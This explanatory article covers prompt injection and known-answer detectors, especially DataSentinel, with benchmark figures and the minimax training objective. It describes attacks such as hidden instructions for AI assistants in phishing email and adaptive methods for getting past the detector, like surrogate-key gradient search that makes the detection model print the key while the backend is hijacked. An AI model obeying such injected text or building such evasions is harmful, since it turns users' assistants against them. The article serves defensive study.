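# Query-Only Adaptive Attacks on Known-Answer Detectors of Prompt Injection

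## How text in an LLM's input can take over its task

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker writes instructions into text the software will process, and the model follows them instead of doing the task its user or developer set. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, lists prompt injection first among risks to LLM applications because the impact is high and the attack is easy to reproduce. Developers have tried retraining the model, rewording the prompt and restricting what the model can do. Many also screen outside text before the model works on it. One screening method, known-answer detection, checks whether an LLM can still repeat a secret key when the suspect text is in its input.

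### Instructions and data in one string

An LLM application usually fetches some outside data, joins it to an instruction and sends the result to a model as a single prompt. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as string concatenation, sometimes with special delimiters to mark where the parts begin. The model that receives the prompt and does the application's work is called the backend LLM.

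*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, by Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), uses an assistant that summarises unread email as its running example. When the user asks for a summary, the application pastes the unread messages below the request and returns what the backend LLM writes. Anyone who knows the user's address can therefore put text into the prompt. A stranger could send a message telling the model to skip the summary and write a reply that urges the reader to sign something at a malicious link. The prompt would then contain two instructions, and the model would have only wording and context to tell which is a command and which is material to summarise. If it treats the stranger's instruction as a command, it does the stranger's task instead of the user's.

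Criminals already send emails like this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (October 2026) describes a phishing campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which each email carried a conventional lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. The hidden instructions could make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent, so that a user who had skipped it would go back and open it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

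Databases once had much the same problem with SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before any outside text goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this defence does not carry over to LLMs, because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser keep code and data apart, while natural language has no such grammar and developers train LLMs to follow instructions wherever they appear. Delimiters, role labels and written warnings to the model are useful engineering practice, but they do not create a hard security boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out.

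David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thought it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025, he wrote that an LLM makes no distinction between data and instructions, since it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). He advised limiting the damage with safeguards that do not themselves depend on an LLM, and reconsidering the use of an LLM where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August that the NCSC had given similar advice on autonomous agents, urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

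David C argues cautiously from how the models work. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in any architecture that runs trusted and untrusted text through one shared representation without an enforced separation. Even if the proof is correct, it rules out only perfect prevention. A defence that stops most attacks could still be well worth having, and how often a given attack gets past a given defence still has to be measured.

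### A notation for hijacking

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) presented what they describe as the first formal framework for prompt injection in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. Later work on detectors, including *DataSentinel* (2025), uses the same terms with slightly different symbols. A task consists of an instruction $s$, data $x$ and a desired output $y$. The target task, marked with a subscript $t$, is the one the application is built to do. The injected task, marked with a subscript $e$, is the one the attacker wants the backend LLM to do instead.

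| | Target task | Injected task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | $s_t$: summarise the unread emails | $s_e$: write a particular reply instead |
| Data | $x_t$: the unread emails | $x_e$: a request to sign at a malicious link |
| Desired output | $y_t$: a short summary | $y_e$: a reply containing the link |

Write $f$ for the backend LLM and $\|$ for joining two strings. With clean data, the application gets $f(s_t \| x_t) = y_t$. The attacker then works $s_e$ and $x_e$ into the target data, which turns it into contaminated data $x_c$, and the hijacking succeeds when

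$$f(s_t \| x_c) = y_e.$$

The user's instruction $s_t$ still precedes the contaminated data, unchanged. Choudhary and colleagues use the equals sign loosely. They count the target task as done when the response means the same as $y_t$, which is sensible because two good summaries seldom match word for word. An attacker who controls all of the target data can also leave out the benign text, so that $x_c$ contains only the attack. The stranger in the email example can't do this, because they control only one message among many.

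The injected task can be the same as the target task. Liu and colleagues mention a spammer who wants a spam filter to label one post "non-spam", which is an ordinary answer for a spam filter to give. Such an attacker may need no injected instruction, only data worded so that the filter misjudges it. *DataSentinel* classes this with adversarial examples, an older kind of attack in which small changes to an input cause a wrong answer. Any detector that works by noticing a competing instruction may miss such an attack, because the data may not contain one.

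### The user as victim

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* defines prompt injection as indirect when the hostile text arrives through outside data and the user is the victim, and as direct when the user types the hostile text and is the adversary. For example, an injection is indirect when a stranger writes to an inbox and the application passes the message to the assistant. *SoK* (2026) instead calls an injection direct if the attacker's text is in the user's message, and indirect if it is in a data segment such as a web page or a tool's output. The two definitions mostly agree, but they differ when an innocent user copies a stranger's text into a chat window, which is direct by location although the user is still the victim.

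A user's own misuse of a chatbot is more often called jailbreaking. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreak as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as a bad actor working against the intent of the user. So jailbreakers usually want harmful content, whereas prompt injectors target a particular person's private data, files or outgoing mail.

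The distinction also affects how a detector performs in practice. As Jacob and colleagues observe, people are unlikely to attack themselves, so ordinary chat traffic almost never contains injections and nearly every alarm on it will be false.

### What a detector returns and what its errors cost

A detector sits between the outside data and the backend LLM and classifies each piece of data as clean or contaminated. Clean data goes to the LLM unaltered. If the detector classifies the data as contaminated, the application drops it or stops and asks a person. Detectors are appealing largely because a developer can put one in front of an existing model without retraining it. The developer of a single application can run a detector on that application's queries, or the model provider can run one on everybody's. The provider's job is harder because its detector must also avoid flagging ordinary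 chat traffic.

A detector can fail in two ways. In a false negative, it lets contaminated data through, so the stranger's message reaches the backend LLM, which may then write the reply with the link. The false negative rate is the share of contaminated inputs that pass as clean, and the detection rate is one minus this. In a false positive, the detector flags clean data, so the summary leaves out a real message or never appears. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists interrupted work, reduced trust in the safeguard and extra operating expense as effects of false alarms. After enough false alarms, a user will presumably also switch the detector off.

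A false positive rate of about one per cent sounds modest. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a comparison of fifteen detectors, measured 1.2% on business emails for one of them, ProtectAI v2. Suppose a detector with that rate screens 10,000 emails, of which ten are contaminated, and suppose it catches nine of the ten. It will also flag 1.2% of the 9,990 clean emails, which comes to about 120 false alarms. Of the 129 emails it flags, nine deserve it, or 7%. More generally, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are contaminated, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, the fraction of alarms that are real is

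$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the false alarms in the denominator swamp everything else. A perfect detection rate would hardly help here, as it would mean ten real alarms among 130. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% helps a great deal, and leaves about ten false alarms beside the nine real ones. (One contaminated email in a thousand is a made-up figure. With a lower share the ratio gets worse.)

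False alarms also become more likely as a task includes more inputs. If a summary covers 50 clean emails, and the detector wrongly flags each one with an independent probability of 1.2%, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.988^{50}$, or about 45%. An error rate measured on email may not hold for other data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an AI agent using tools such as calendars and bank accounts, Liu found that ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs, enough to block 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had changed.

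Jacob and colleagues compare prompt injection detectors that give each input a score. The operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm, and raising it reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their own detector catches 65.3% of the attacks in their benchmark, while PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, catches 9.4%.

Sometimes no threshold separates attacks from harmless inputs well. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the detectors trained specifically on injections scored above 0.96 out of 1 on $F_1$, a standard measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, when the test data resembled their training data. But they also flagged 38% and 47% of a set of harmless inputs that merely touched on security. About a third of the harmless inputs they wrongly blocked got an injection probability above 0.9, well within the range of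 real attacks.

### Attackers who know the defence

Installing a detector changes the attacks that people send, but not the clean email. An attack is adaptive if its author designs it with knowledge of the defence it must pass. This can be as simple as reading how a detector works and wording an email to get past it.

The common way to test a defence is to run a collection of published attacks against it and report the share it stops. Liu and colleagues did this in 2023 with five attacks and ten defences, across ten LLMs and seven tasks, and found none of the defences sufficient. They proposed their attacks as a minimal baseline for future work, which seems the right way to treat any such list. Failure on known attacks shows that a defence has a serious problem, but a buyer learns fairly little from a pass.

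One problem with testing on a fixed list of attacks is that a detector can learn what the list looks like. With the false positive rate held at 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a public benchmark, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu traced the gap to PIGuard's training data, which contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, though none of the attack strings in the test. The detection rate fell because the test switched from one fixed list to another, not because an attacker had adapted.

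A deeper problem is that the score is an average, and an attacker needs only one attack that works. If a detector stops 99 of 100 known attacks, its detection rate on that list is 99%, but an attacker can send the hundredth or write a new one. David C similarly argues, about filters that block known bad phrases, that there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack. A defender needs to know whether some $x_c$ exists that passes the detector and still hijacks the backend LLM, and how hard it is to find.

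Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two of the defences were prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task, and spotlighting, which uses special delimiters to make the intended task stand out. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, and an automated search for better wording raised that to over 95%. The researchers used a lot of computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, so their results show that these defences can be broken but are weaker evidence of how easily an ordinary criminal could do so.

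Liu tested only fixed attacks and treats every detection rate in the 2026 comparison as an upper bound. A detector's false positive rate does not depend on the attacker, so a buyer can estimate it from a sample of their own clean mail. Its false negative rate has no single value, because it depends on who writes the contaminated mail and how much they know about the detector.

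## How known-answer detection works

Known-answer detection tries to limit what an attacker can know by using a secret key, a random string that the defender generates after the attacker has written the email. A second model, the detection LLM, is then instructed to repeat the key, with the email included in its prompt. The detector checks only whether the response contains the key, not how the email is worded.

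### One check, step by step

Choudhary and colleagues write $g$ for the detection LLM, $k$ for the secret key and $s_d(k)$ for the detection instruction, which asks the model to repeat $k$ once and ignore the text that follows. To check some untrusted data $x$, the detector does the following:

1. It draws a random key $k$, for example DGDSGNH.
2. It writes the detection instruction $s_d(k)$ with that key in it.
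3. It joins the untrusted data to the end, which gives the prompt $s_d(k) \| x$.
4. It sends this prompt to $g$.
5. It searches the output for $k$ and flags $x$ as contaminated if $k$ is missing.

As a formula, the rule is

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \text{contaminated} & \text{if } k \notin g(s_d(k) \| x) \\ \text{clean} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the email assistant example, suppose a colleague writes to move Thursday's meeting to three o'clock. The detection LLM receives the detection instruction followed by the email, and outputs DGDSGNH. The detector finds the key in this output and lets the email through. The application then builds a separate prompt from its own instruction $s_t$ and the email, without the key or the detection instruction, and the backend LLM writes the summary. Each clean email therefore goes through two LLM calls with different instructions.

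Suppose the stranger's message arrives, with its command to skip the summary and write a reply containing a malicious link. If the detection LLM follows that command, its output will not contain the key, so the detector flags the message and the backend LLM never receives it. Hijacking the detection LLM does no harm because the detector only searches the output for the key and then discards it.

*DataSentinel* gives a real example of such outputs from a detection LLM fine-tuned to be easy to hijack. Given a one-sentence film review, the model output the key. When the researchers appended an instruction to classify the sentiment of a second review, it output only "negative".

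The rule only requires the output to include the key, so clean mail still passes if the model puts a polite phrase before the key. But an output that contains both the key and the attacker's text also passes.

The check doesn't use the application's own instruction, so an outside company can run one detector for many applications. The check is also fast. In *DataSentinel*'s tests, a query to Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, took about 1.6 seconds, while the backend LLM took 15.3 seconds to do its task.

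The detector classifies $x$ as a whole. If an application joins fifty emails and checks them as a single string, detecting an injection in one email flags all fifty without showing which one contains it. Liu and colleagues point out that detection alone still results in denial of service unless the application can recover the clean data, so an attacker who can't hijack the assistant may still be able to stop it from working.

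### Why a missing key suggests an injection

When a prompt injection succeeds, the LLM stops following the instruction that came before the data. Known-answer detection tries to provoke this by instructing the model to repeat a key, so the defender already knows the correct answer. A model that obeys a competing instruction won't repeat the key, so a missing key is evidence that the data contains one.

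This reasoning assumes that the detection LLM repeats the key whenever the data is clean, that it follows any injected instruction, and that following the instruction keeps the key out of the output. The detector gives a false positive if the model fails to repeat the key when the data is clean, and a false negative if the model ignores an injected instruction or follows it but still outputs the key. An attacker who knows the method can try to make the model both follow the injected instruction and output the key, so that the detector classifies the data as clean.

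Clean data can cause false positives. Ordinary emails often contain instructions meant for the human reader, such as a request to confirm attendance by Friday. *DataSentinel* acknowledges that harmless instructions in the data may trigger its fine-tuned detector, and they presumably may trigger an untuned one too.

Unusually for a defence, known-answer detection needs a model that is easy to hijack. A model that always ignored commands in outside text would be ideal as the backend LLM but useless as the detection LLM, since it would repeat the key whether or not the data was contaminated. Similarly, a detection instruction that tells the model to ignore the text that follows makes clean data more likely to pass, but it should do the same for contaminated data. Liu and colleagues suggested looking for a detection instruction that injected instructions override easily. *DataSentinel* instead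 fine-tunes the model to follow injected instructions more readily. A developer who does neither and switches to a newer model that better resists prompt injection may get a worse detector.

### Guessing the key

Both Liu and colleagues and *DataSentinel* use keys of seven random characters. If these are capital letters, as in the example above, the number of possible keys is

$$26^7 = 8{,}031{,}810{,}176,$$

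or about 8 billion. An attacker who gets the detection LLM to output one guess has a one in 8 billion chance of passing. If the attacker sends a million emails with one guess in each, and the detector draws a new key every time, the chance that at least one passes is about one in 8,000.

Because the output only has to include the key, the attacker could have the model print a long run of letters, but this doesn't help much. A run of 10,000 letters contains at most 9,994 different seven-letter strings, so the probability that it includes the key is at most about one in 800,000. Adding lower-case letters and digits to the alphabet would raise the number of possible keys from 8 billion to about 3.5 trillion, but guessing is already impractical without them.

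These odds hold only if the software draws each key uniformly at random and uses it once. If a detector keeps the same key for months, anyone who finds it in a log can have the detection LLM print it in every later attack. An old key doesn't help an attacker if the detector uses a new one for each check.

*DataSentinel* assumes an attacker who knows the detection LLM's weights and the template of the detection instruction, but not the key, and compares this to the standard assumption about secret keys in cryptography. The comparison is limited because a password works only when the person who has to supply it may not know it, and the detection instruction tells the detection LLM the key. If the key appears in the output, the model almost certainly copied it from the detection instruction, which rules out a lucky guess by the attacker. But this does not show that the model ignored the email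 or that the email is clean.

### From a Twitter post to a benchmark

Liu and colleagues credit known-answer detection to a 2022 Twitter post by Yohei Nakajima, an investor and software developer. They formally described and tested the method in a 2023 paper, which appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024.

Their tests used GPT-4 both to detect attacks and to run the application. The strongest of their five attacks, Combined Attack, uses several older techniques together. Known-answer detection missed 0% to 12% of these attacks, depending on the target task. It raised false alarms on only one of the seven tasks, hate detection, where it flagged 7% of the clean texts. Asking GPT-4 directly whether it would let the text through to a chatbot caught every attack, but also flagged 15% to 93% of the clean texts.

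Simpler attacks were sometimes better at evading the detector. The table below shows Liu and colleagues' results for three of them, with grammar correction as the target task and sentiment analysis as the injected task. The last column is the average score on the injected task for the inputs the detector missed.

| Attack | Share missed | Score on the injected task |
|---|---|---|
| Injected task simply added to the data | 53% | 0.75 |
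| Command to disregard earlier instructions | 76% | 0.92 |
| False claim that the target task is finished | 86% | 0.88 |

GPT-4 repeated the key when the contaminated text was in its prompt, but then usually did the attacker's task when the same text followed the grammar instruction. None of these attacks was adaptive. *DataSentinel* later pointed out that whether an LLM follows an injected instruction depends on the instruction before it. The two results may have differed because GPT-4 could repeat a key without using the text, but had to work through the text to correct its grammar.

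The detector performed worst on grammar correction. It missed none of these attacks when the target task was to spot duplicate sentences. Liu and colleagues concluded that known-answer detection was the most effective detection method they tried, but still not sufficient. They tested only one wording of the detection instruction and left adaptive attacks to future work. The exact percentages are out of date because they come from a 2023 model.

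### The untuned detector against its rivals

*DataSentinel* repeated the comparison in 2025 on the same seven kinds of task, this time testing known-answer detection against a different set of detectors. Known-answer detection ran on Mistral-7B without fine-tuning. The first of the other detectors asked the same model zero-shot, meaning without examples, whether the data contained injected instructions. The second was Mistral-7B fine-tuned to classify data as clean or contaminated. The third converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on the embeddings. The fourth was PromptGuard, Meta's ready-made classifier.

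The attack was NeuralExec, which uses the backend LLM's gradients to find strings that make the LLM more likely to follow an injected instruction. The false positive rates below are ranges across the seven target tasks, with 100 clean texts per task, and the false negative rates are ranges across the seven injected tasks.

| Detector | False positive rate | False negative rate under NeuralExec |
|---|---|---|
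| Known-answer detection, untuned | 0.01–0.10 | 0.00–0.21 |
| Zero-shot question | 0.89–1.00 | 0.08–1.00 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.10–0.98 | 0.20–0.55 |
| Embedding classifier | 0.00–0.73 | 0.24–0.31 |
| PromptGuard | 0.60–1.00 | 0.00 |

Averaged over the tasks, known-answer detection flagged about 91% of the contaminated texts and 7% of the clean ones. The zero-shot question flagged 74% of the contaminated texts and 95% of the clean ones, and the fine-tuned classifier flagged 66% and 72%, so an alarm from either was, if anything, a sign that the text was clean. PromptGuard flagged all the contaminated texts but also 87% of the clean ones. This is consistent with its poor results in the test by Jacob and colleagues, which allowed very few false alarms.

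Known-answer detection clearly outperformed the other detectors in this comparison, but they were rather weak. The researchers trained two of them, both classifiers, on only 1,000 examples from one summarisation dataset and one kind of attack. The embedding classifier raised no false alarms on clean texts from that dataset, but it flagged 73% of the clean texts in the hate detection task. It had probably learned what the dataset looked like, as PIGuard seems to have done with BIPIA. Untuned known-answer detection avoids this problem because it has no training examples to memorise.

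The researchers also counted a text as flagged if PromptGuard labelled it either an injection or a jailbreak, which can only have added to its false alarms. Meta has since replaced that version with Llama Prompt Guard 2, which *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes as representative of classifiers that handle paraphrased attacks better than fixed rules do but often flag legitimate questions about prompt injection. Four of the five people who wrote *DataSentinel* had worked on the earlier benchmark, so the two comparisons that favour known-answer detection are not independent.

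Even the winner's 7% false positive rate would be a nuisance in practice. If errors are independent, as before, checking fifty clean emails one at a time before summarizing them would produce at least one false alarm about 97% of the time.

The false negative rates need even more caution because NeuralExec is designed to hijack the backend LLM, not to evade known-answer detection. Even the highest rate, 21% with hate detection as the injected task, reflects an attacker who wasn't trying to avoid the detector.

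Other kinds of attack can do far better without naming or guessing the key. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) tested untuned known-answer detection on malicious tool documents, which are descriptions written to make an AI agent choose the attacker's tool. The detector used much the same detection instruction and missed all of them. A tool description can get the agent to choose the tool by advertising it, without giving any command. If these descriptions worked that way, the detection LLM had no competing instruction to follow, so it repeated the key.

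## DataSentinel, a detector trained to be easily hijacked

An untuned detection LLM sometimes ignores an injected instruction and repeats the key, so the detector classifies the attack as clean. DataSentinel is a known-answer detector meant to reduce these misses. Yupei Liu and four colleagues fine-tuned its detection LLM, training an existing model further so that it follows injected instructions more readily. They presented the method in *DataSentinel* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025 and released the fine-tuned model, which several other groups have since tested.

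### Why the detection LLM should be the easier one to hijack

If the stranger's email hijacks the backend LLM but not the detection LLM, the detection LLM repeats the key, the application passes the email on, and the backend LLM writes the reply with the malicious link. This is a security failure. If the email hijacks only the detection LLM, the detector flags it and the user loses a message containing an attack that would have failed, which hardly matters. The detection LLM $g$ should therefore be at least as easy to hijack as the backend LLM $f$, in the sense that any text that hijacks $f$ also hijacks $g$.

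Using the same model for both jobs doesn't guarantee this, as GPT-4's misses on grammar correction showed. A company that runs one detector for many applications has a harder task, because $g$ must be easier to hijack than every backend LLM its customers use.

Fine-tuning can make $g$ less resistant to injected instructions without changing $f$, but if $g$ omitted the key whenever the data contained anything like an instruction, it would flag a lot of ordinary mail. The training therefore has to make $g$ omit the key on contaminated data and repeat it on clean data.

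### The minimax objective

The developers trained the detector on contaminated examples generated to target its current version, because a model trained only on a fixed collection of published attacks might have learned only that collection. *DataSentinel* describes this training as a game in which an attacker looks for text that beats the detector and a defender adjusts the detector in response. This is a minimax problem, meaning that one player minimises a quantity that the other maximises.

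The exact statement of the problem uses a loss, $\ell(g(p), k)$, which measures how far the model $g$ is from producing an output $k$ on a prompt $p$. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that $g$ assigns to $k$. If $g$ would output the key with a probability of 99%, the loss is about 0.01, and at 0.1% it is about 6.9. A small loss on the key thus means that the data will probably pass.

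For one clean text $x_t$ and one injected task with desired output $y_e$, a simplified form of the objective is

$$\min_{g}\Big[\,\ell\big(g(s_d(k)\|x_t),\,k\big)+\max_{x_c}\Big(-\ell\big(g(s_d(k)\|x_c),\,k\big)-\ell\big(f(s_t\|x_c),\,y_e\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Actual training averages over many examples and can give the three terms different weights.

The inner step maximises over $x_c$, with $g$ held fixed. The expression in the round brackets is largest when both its losses are small, which happens when the detection LLM is likely to output the key and the backend LLM is likely to output what the attacker wants. The inner step therefore searches for contaminated data that passes the detector and hijacks the backend LLM.

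The outer step holds the contaminated data fixed and minimises over $g$. The developers update the detection LLM's weights so that its loss on the key is small for clean data and large for the contaminated data found in the inner step.

Each of the three terms prevents a useless solution. Without the clean-data term, the easiest way to lower the objective would be a model that never outputs the key and so flags everything. Without the term for $g$ on contaminated data, a model that always repeats the key would minimize the objective. The backend term doesn't contain $g$, so the outer step can't change it, but it affects which text the inner step selects. Without it, the inner step could select a harmless sentence that rightly passes the detector, and the outer step would then train the model to flag harmless sentences.

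The objective also does not distinguish between the ways contaminated data can pass. The detection LLM may ignore the injected instruction and repeat the key, or it may follow an injected instruction that leads it to output the key. Both give a small loss on $k$, so a perfect inner step would find texts of both kinds and the outer step would train against both.

In practice, however, the inner step is never perfect. Mistral-7B, the model that the developers fine-tuned, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token texts, and a search can examine only a tiny fraction of them. The detector is therefore trained against only the worst attacks that the search finds, and it may not do as well as possible against the worst attack that exists, as a minimax solution would.

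### Three rounds of training

The developers approximated the solution by alternating between the two steps. They first held the detection LLM fixed and made the contaminated data more effective using gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the losses. Then they held the data fixed and updated the model's weights. In the next round they adapted the contaminated data to the updated model, which might now easily catch data that had evaded the old version.

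DataSentinel's training used 500 summarisation examples and three rounds, and took about three hours on a GPU. In principle, almost any company could repeat it on its own data. However, *AlignSentinel* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, notes that the training code is not public. It retrained the other trainable detectors on its own data but had to use DataSentinel as released.

The training examples all come from summarisation, so good performance on other tasks would suggest that the model had learned something more general than what summarisation data looks like. Training also lasts only three rounds. If each round ends with an update to the detection LLM, as the alternation implies, the final version never faced an attack adapted to it during training, so its performance against such attacks has to be tested separately.

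### Results on existing attacks

The evaluation covered seven target tasks: duplicate sentence detection, grammar correction, hate detection, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), sentiment analysis, spam detection and summarisation. It used nine existing attacks, including NeuralExec and PLeak, which optimises text until the backend LLM reveals its own instruction. *DataSentinel* reports false positive rates near 0 and false negative rates of at most 0.07.

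This is a clear improvement on the same method without fine-tuning, which flagged 7% of clean texts on average and missed up to 21% of NeuralExec injections. It also compares well with the classifier that the same researchers trained on summarisation data, whose false positive rate reached 98% on other tasks. Fine-tuning a model to fail to repeat the key when a text contains an injection seems to have generalised across tasks much better than fine-tuning it to output a label.

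Choudhary and colleagues later reproduced the main results on similar data. They ran the released model on the same seven tasks, with 100 clean texts for each. It raised no false alarms on six tasks and flagged 1% of the texts in the seventh, spam detection. It also caught every instance of Combined Attack, the strongest attack from the 2023 benchmark.

Choudhary and colleagues' comparison with the untuned model is harder to interpret. They found that untuned Mistral-7B missed only 0.8% to 8.5% of Combined Attack injections, depending on the injected task, and concluded that fine-tuning had improved the false negative rate only marginally. But their untuned detector also flagged between 79% and 100% of the clean texts, and a detector that flags nearly everything will miss few attacks even if it can't recognise them. The average in *DataSentinel* was only 7%, and neither paper explains the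 gap. Choudhary and colleagues link to the base version of Mistral-7B, which its developer had not trained to follow instructions, and a different version or prompt format in the earlier tests could explain the difference. In either case, fine-tuning helps in practice mostly by reducing false alarms.

This lower false-alarm rate makes each alarm much more likely to be real. One false alarm in 700 clean texts is a rate of about 0.14%. In the earlier example of 10,000 emails, ten of them contaminated, a detector that caught all ten would also flag about 14 clean emails at this rate. Ten of its 24 alarms would be real, compared with nine of 129 for ProtectAI v2 at 1.2%. But the sample is small, and a single false alarm in 700 texts is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to roughly 0.7%, which would mean about 70 false alarms instead of 14. Ordinary business email also contains far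 more requests than film reviews or pairs of duplicate sentences do, which could lead to more false alarms.

### The released model on other data

Other researchers have tested the released model on data less similar to the original seven tasks. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested it on DataSentinel's own benchmark, on AgentDojo, and on a new benchmark with more varied attacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested it on LeakBench, a set of queries that try to make an application reveal its hidden instructions. None of the attacks in these tests was adapted to DataSentinel.

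| Test | Clean inputs flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues, original seven tasks | 0–1% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, DataSentinel's benchmark | 0% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentDojo | 0.01% | 49% |
| Wang and colleagues, new benchmark | 5% | 67% |
| LeakBench | attacks only | 62% |

The new benchmark includes emotional pleas, instructions wrapped in structured formats such as JSON, and inputs that mix legitimate and malicious tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that DataSentinel generalises poorly. However, they were promoting their own detector, and some of their figures are inconsistent, so the exact numbers for this benchmark are unreliable. DataSentinel missed 0%, 55% and 28% of the attacks at the three levels of difficulty, but the overall rate of 67% can't be an average of these because it is higher than all three. The false alarm rates are also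 puzzling, at 40% for the middle level and 100% for the hardest but only 5% overall.

A plausible cause of the 100% is that inputs at the hardest level contain several tasks, and a model trained not to repeat the key when its input contains an instruction may do the same for legitimate tasks. *AlignSentinel* similarly criticizes DataSentinel and other recent detectors for treating any input that contains an instruction as malicious, even if the instruction agrees with what the user wants.

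The AgentDojo result looks more solid and is arguably more worrying. AgentDojo is an established benchmark, and the detector raised almost no false alarms on it but missed about half of the attacks. This suggests that the model mostly kept repeating the key, as an untuned model might. Fine-tuning on 500 summarisation examples may not have made the model easy to hijack with text that looks like the output of a calendar or a bank account.

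On LeakBench, the detector caught 38.3% of the queries, although its developers had reported a false negative rate of 0.00 on PLeak, which has the same goal. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks* argues that the detector missed the others because requests to disclose a hidden prompt may not look like attempts to hijack a model. Another possible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that the detector's model obeyed the requests. The detection instruction comes before the query and contains the key, so a model that obeyed a request to reveal the preceding text could output the key and let the query through.

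Some outside results are good. *WAInjectBench* (2025) compared detectors for web agents, AI systems that operate websites for users. It found that, among individual text detectors, DataSentinel and PromptArmor caught the most attacks, with consistently low false positive rates. PromptArmor relies on GPT-4o, a much larger model than DataSentinel's Mistral-7B. *WAInjectBench* credits DataSentinel's performance to its game-theoretic fine-tuning. DataSentinel can therefore work well outside its original tasks, but a buyer can't assume it will on a particular kind of data.

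### Three adaptive tests

The minimax training was meant to catch attackers who know about the detector. Unlike many developers of defences, DataSentinel's developers tested against such attackers. They tried three attacks designed to pass DataSentinel while still hijacking the backend LLM, two written by hand and one generated with gradients.

The false negative rate was 0.00 on both hand-written attacks. This shows only that the detector resists those two wordings, not hand-written attacks in general. Choudhary and colleagues later defeated the released model with DataFlip, a hand-written attack whose conditional structure they describe as similar to that of the attacks in *DataSentinel*.

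The developers' gradient-based attack was more systematic. The attacker has the detection LLM's weights and can compute how each change to the contaminated data affects the chance that the model outputs the key. Because the real key is unknown, the attacker makes up surrogate keys, puts one into the detection instruction, and adjusts the contaminated data until the detection LLM outputs that key and the backend LLM still performs the injected task.

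The attack then depends on transfer from the surrogate keys to the real one. Data that made the model copy whatever key was in the detection instruction would work with any key, but data that made it print one particular string would fail when the key changed. Optimising over more than one surrogate key should favour data that causes copying, since no single string would match all the keys.

The false negative rate on this attack was at most 0.06 for six of the seven target tasks. For the seventh, sentiment analysis, it was 0.87.

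The low false negative rates are encouraging, but a gradient-based search can produce them either because no effective text exists or because the search isn't good enough to find it. Gradients are less useful for text than for images, because an attacker can't change a word slightly and has to replace it. Nasr and colleagues later got past DataSentinel with a stronger attack, so at least some of the earlier failures were due to the search.

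All three adaptive tests also used the same injected task, sentiment analysis, in which the attacker wants a one-word label as the output. The stranger in the email example wants a persuasive reply with a link in it, and other attackers want a file sent or a password revealed. The choice of injected task can make a considerable difference, as it did in the NeuralExec tests of the untuned detector. The adaptive tests therefore can't show whether 0.06 is typical or whether sentiment analysis is one of the easier tasks to catch.

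### When the attacker wants the same task done

The value of 0.87 occurred when the target and injected tasks were both sentiment analysis. This failure looks much worse than the other results, but it has a different cause from a hijacking that evades the detector.

A shop might use an LLM to label customer reviews as positive or negative, and the maker of a bad toaster might want a negative review labelled positive. Like the spammer who wants a post labelled "non-spam", this attacker only needs the LLM to give a wrong answer to the task it is already doing. A gradient-based search can look for words to add to the review that make the model more likely to answer "positive", and these words need not contain any instruction.

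When the same review goes through the detector, the detection LLM gets a request to repeat the key, followed by a review with some odd words in it. The review contains no competing instruction, so the model outputs the key. The odd words affect how the backend LLM judges the review, which the detection LLM never has to do. They therefore cause the wrong label only when the shop's instruction comes before the review.

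This is an ordinary adversarial example, and *DataSentinel* explains the exception in the same way. The attacker's instruction is the same as the user's ($s_e = s_t$), and only the desired output differs. Making the detection LLM more likely to follow injected instructions can't help, because the data contains none.

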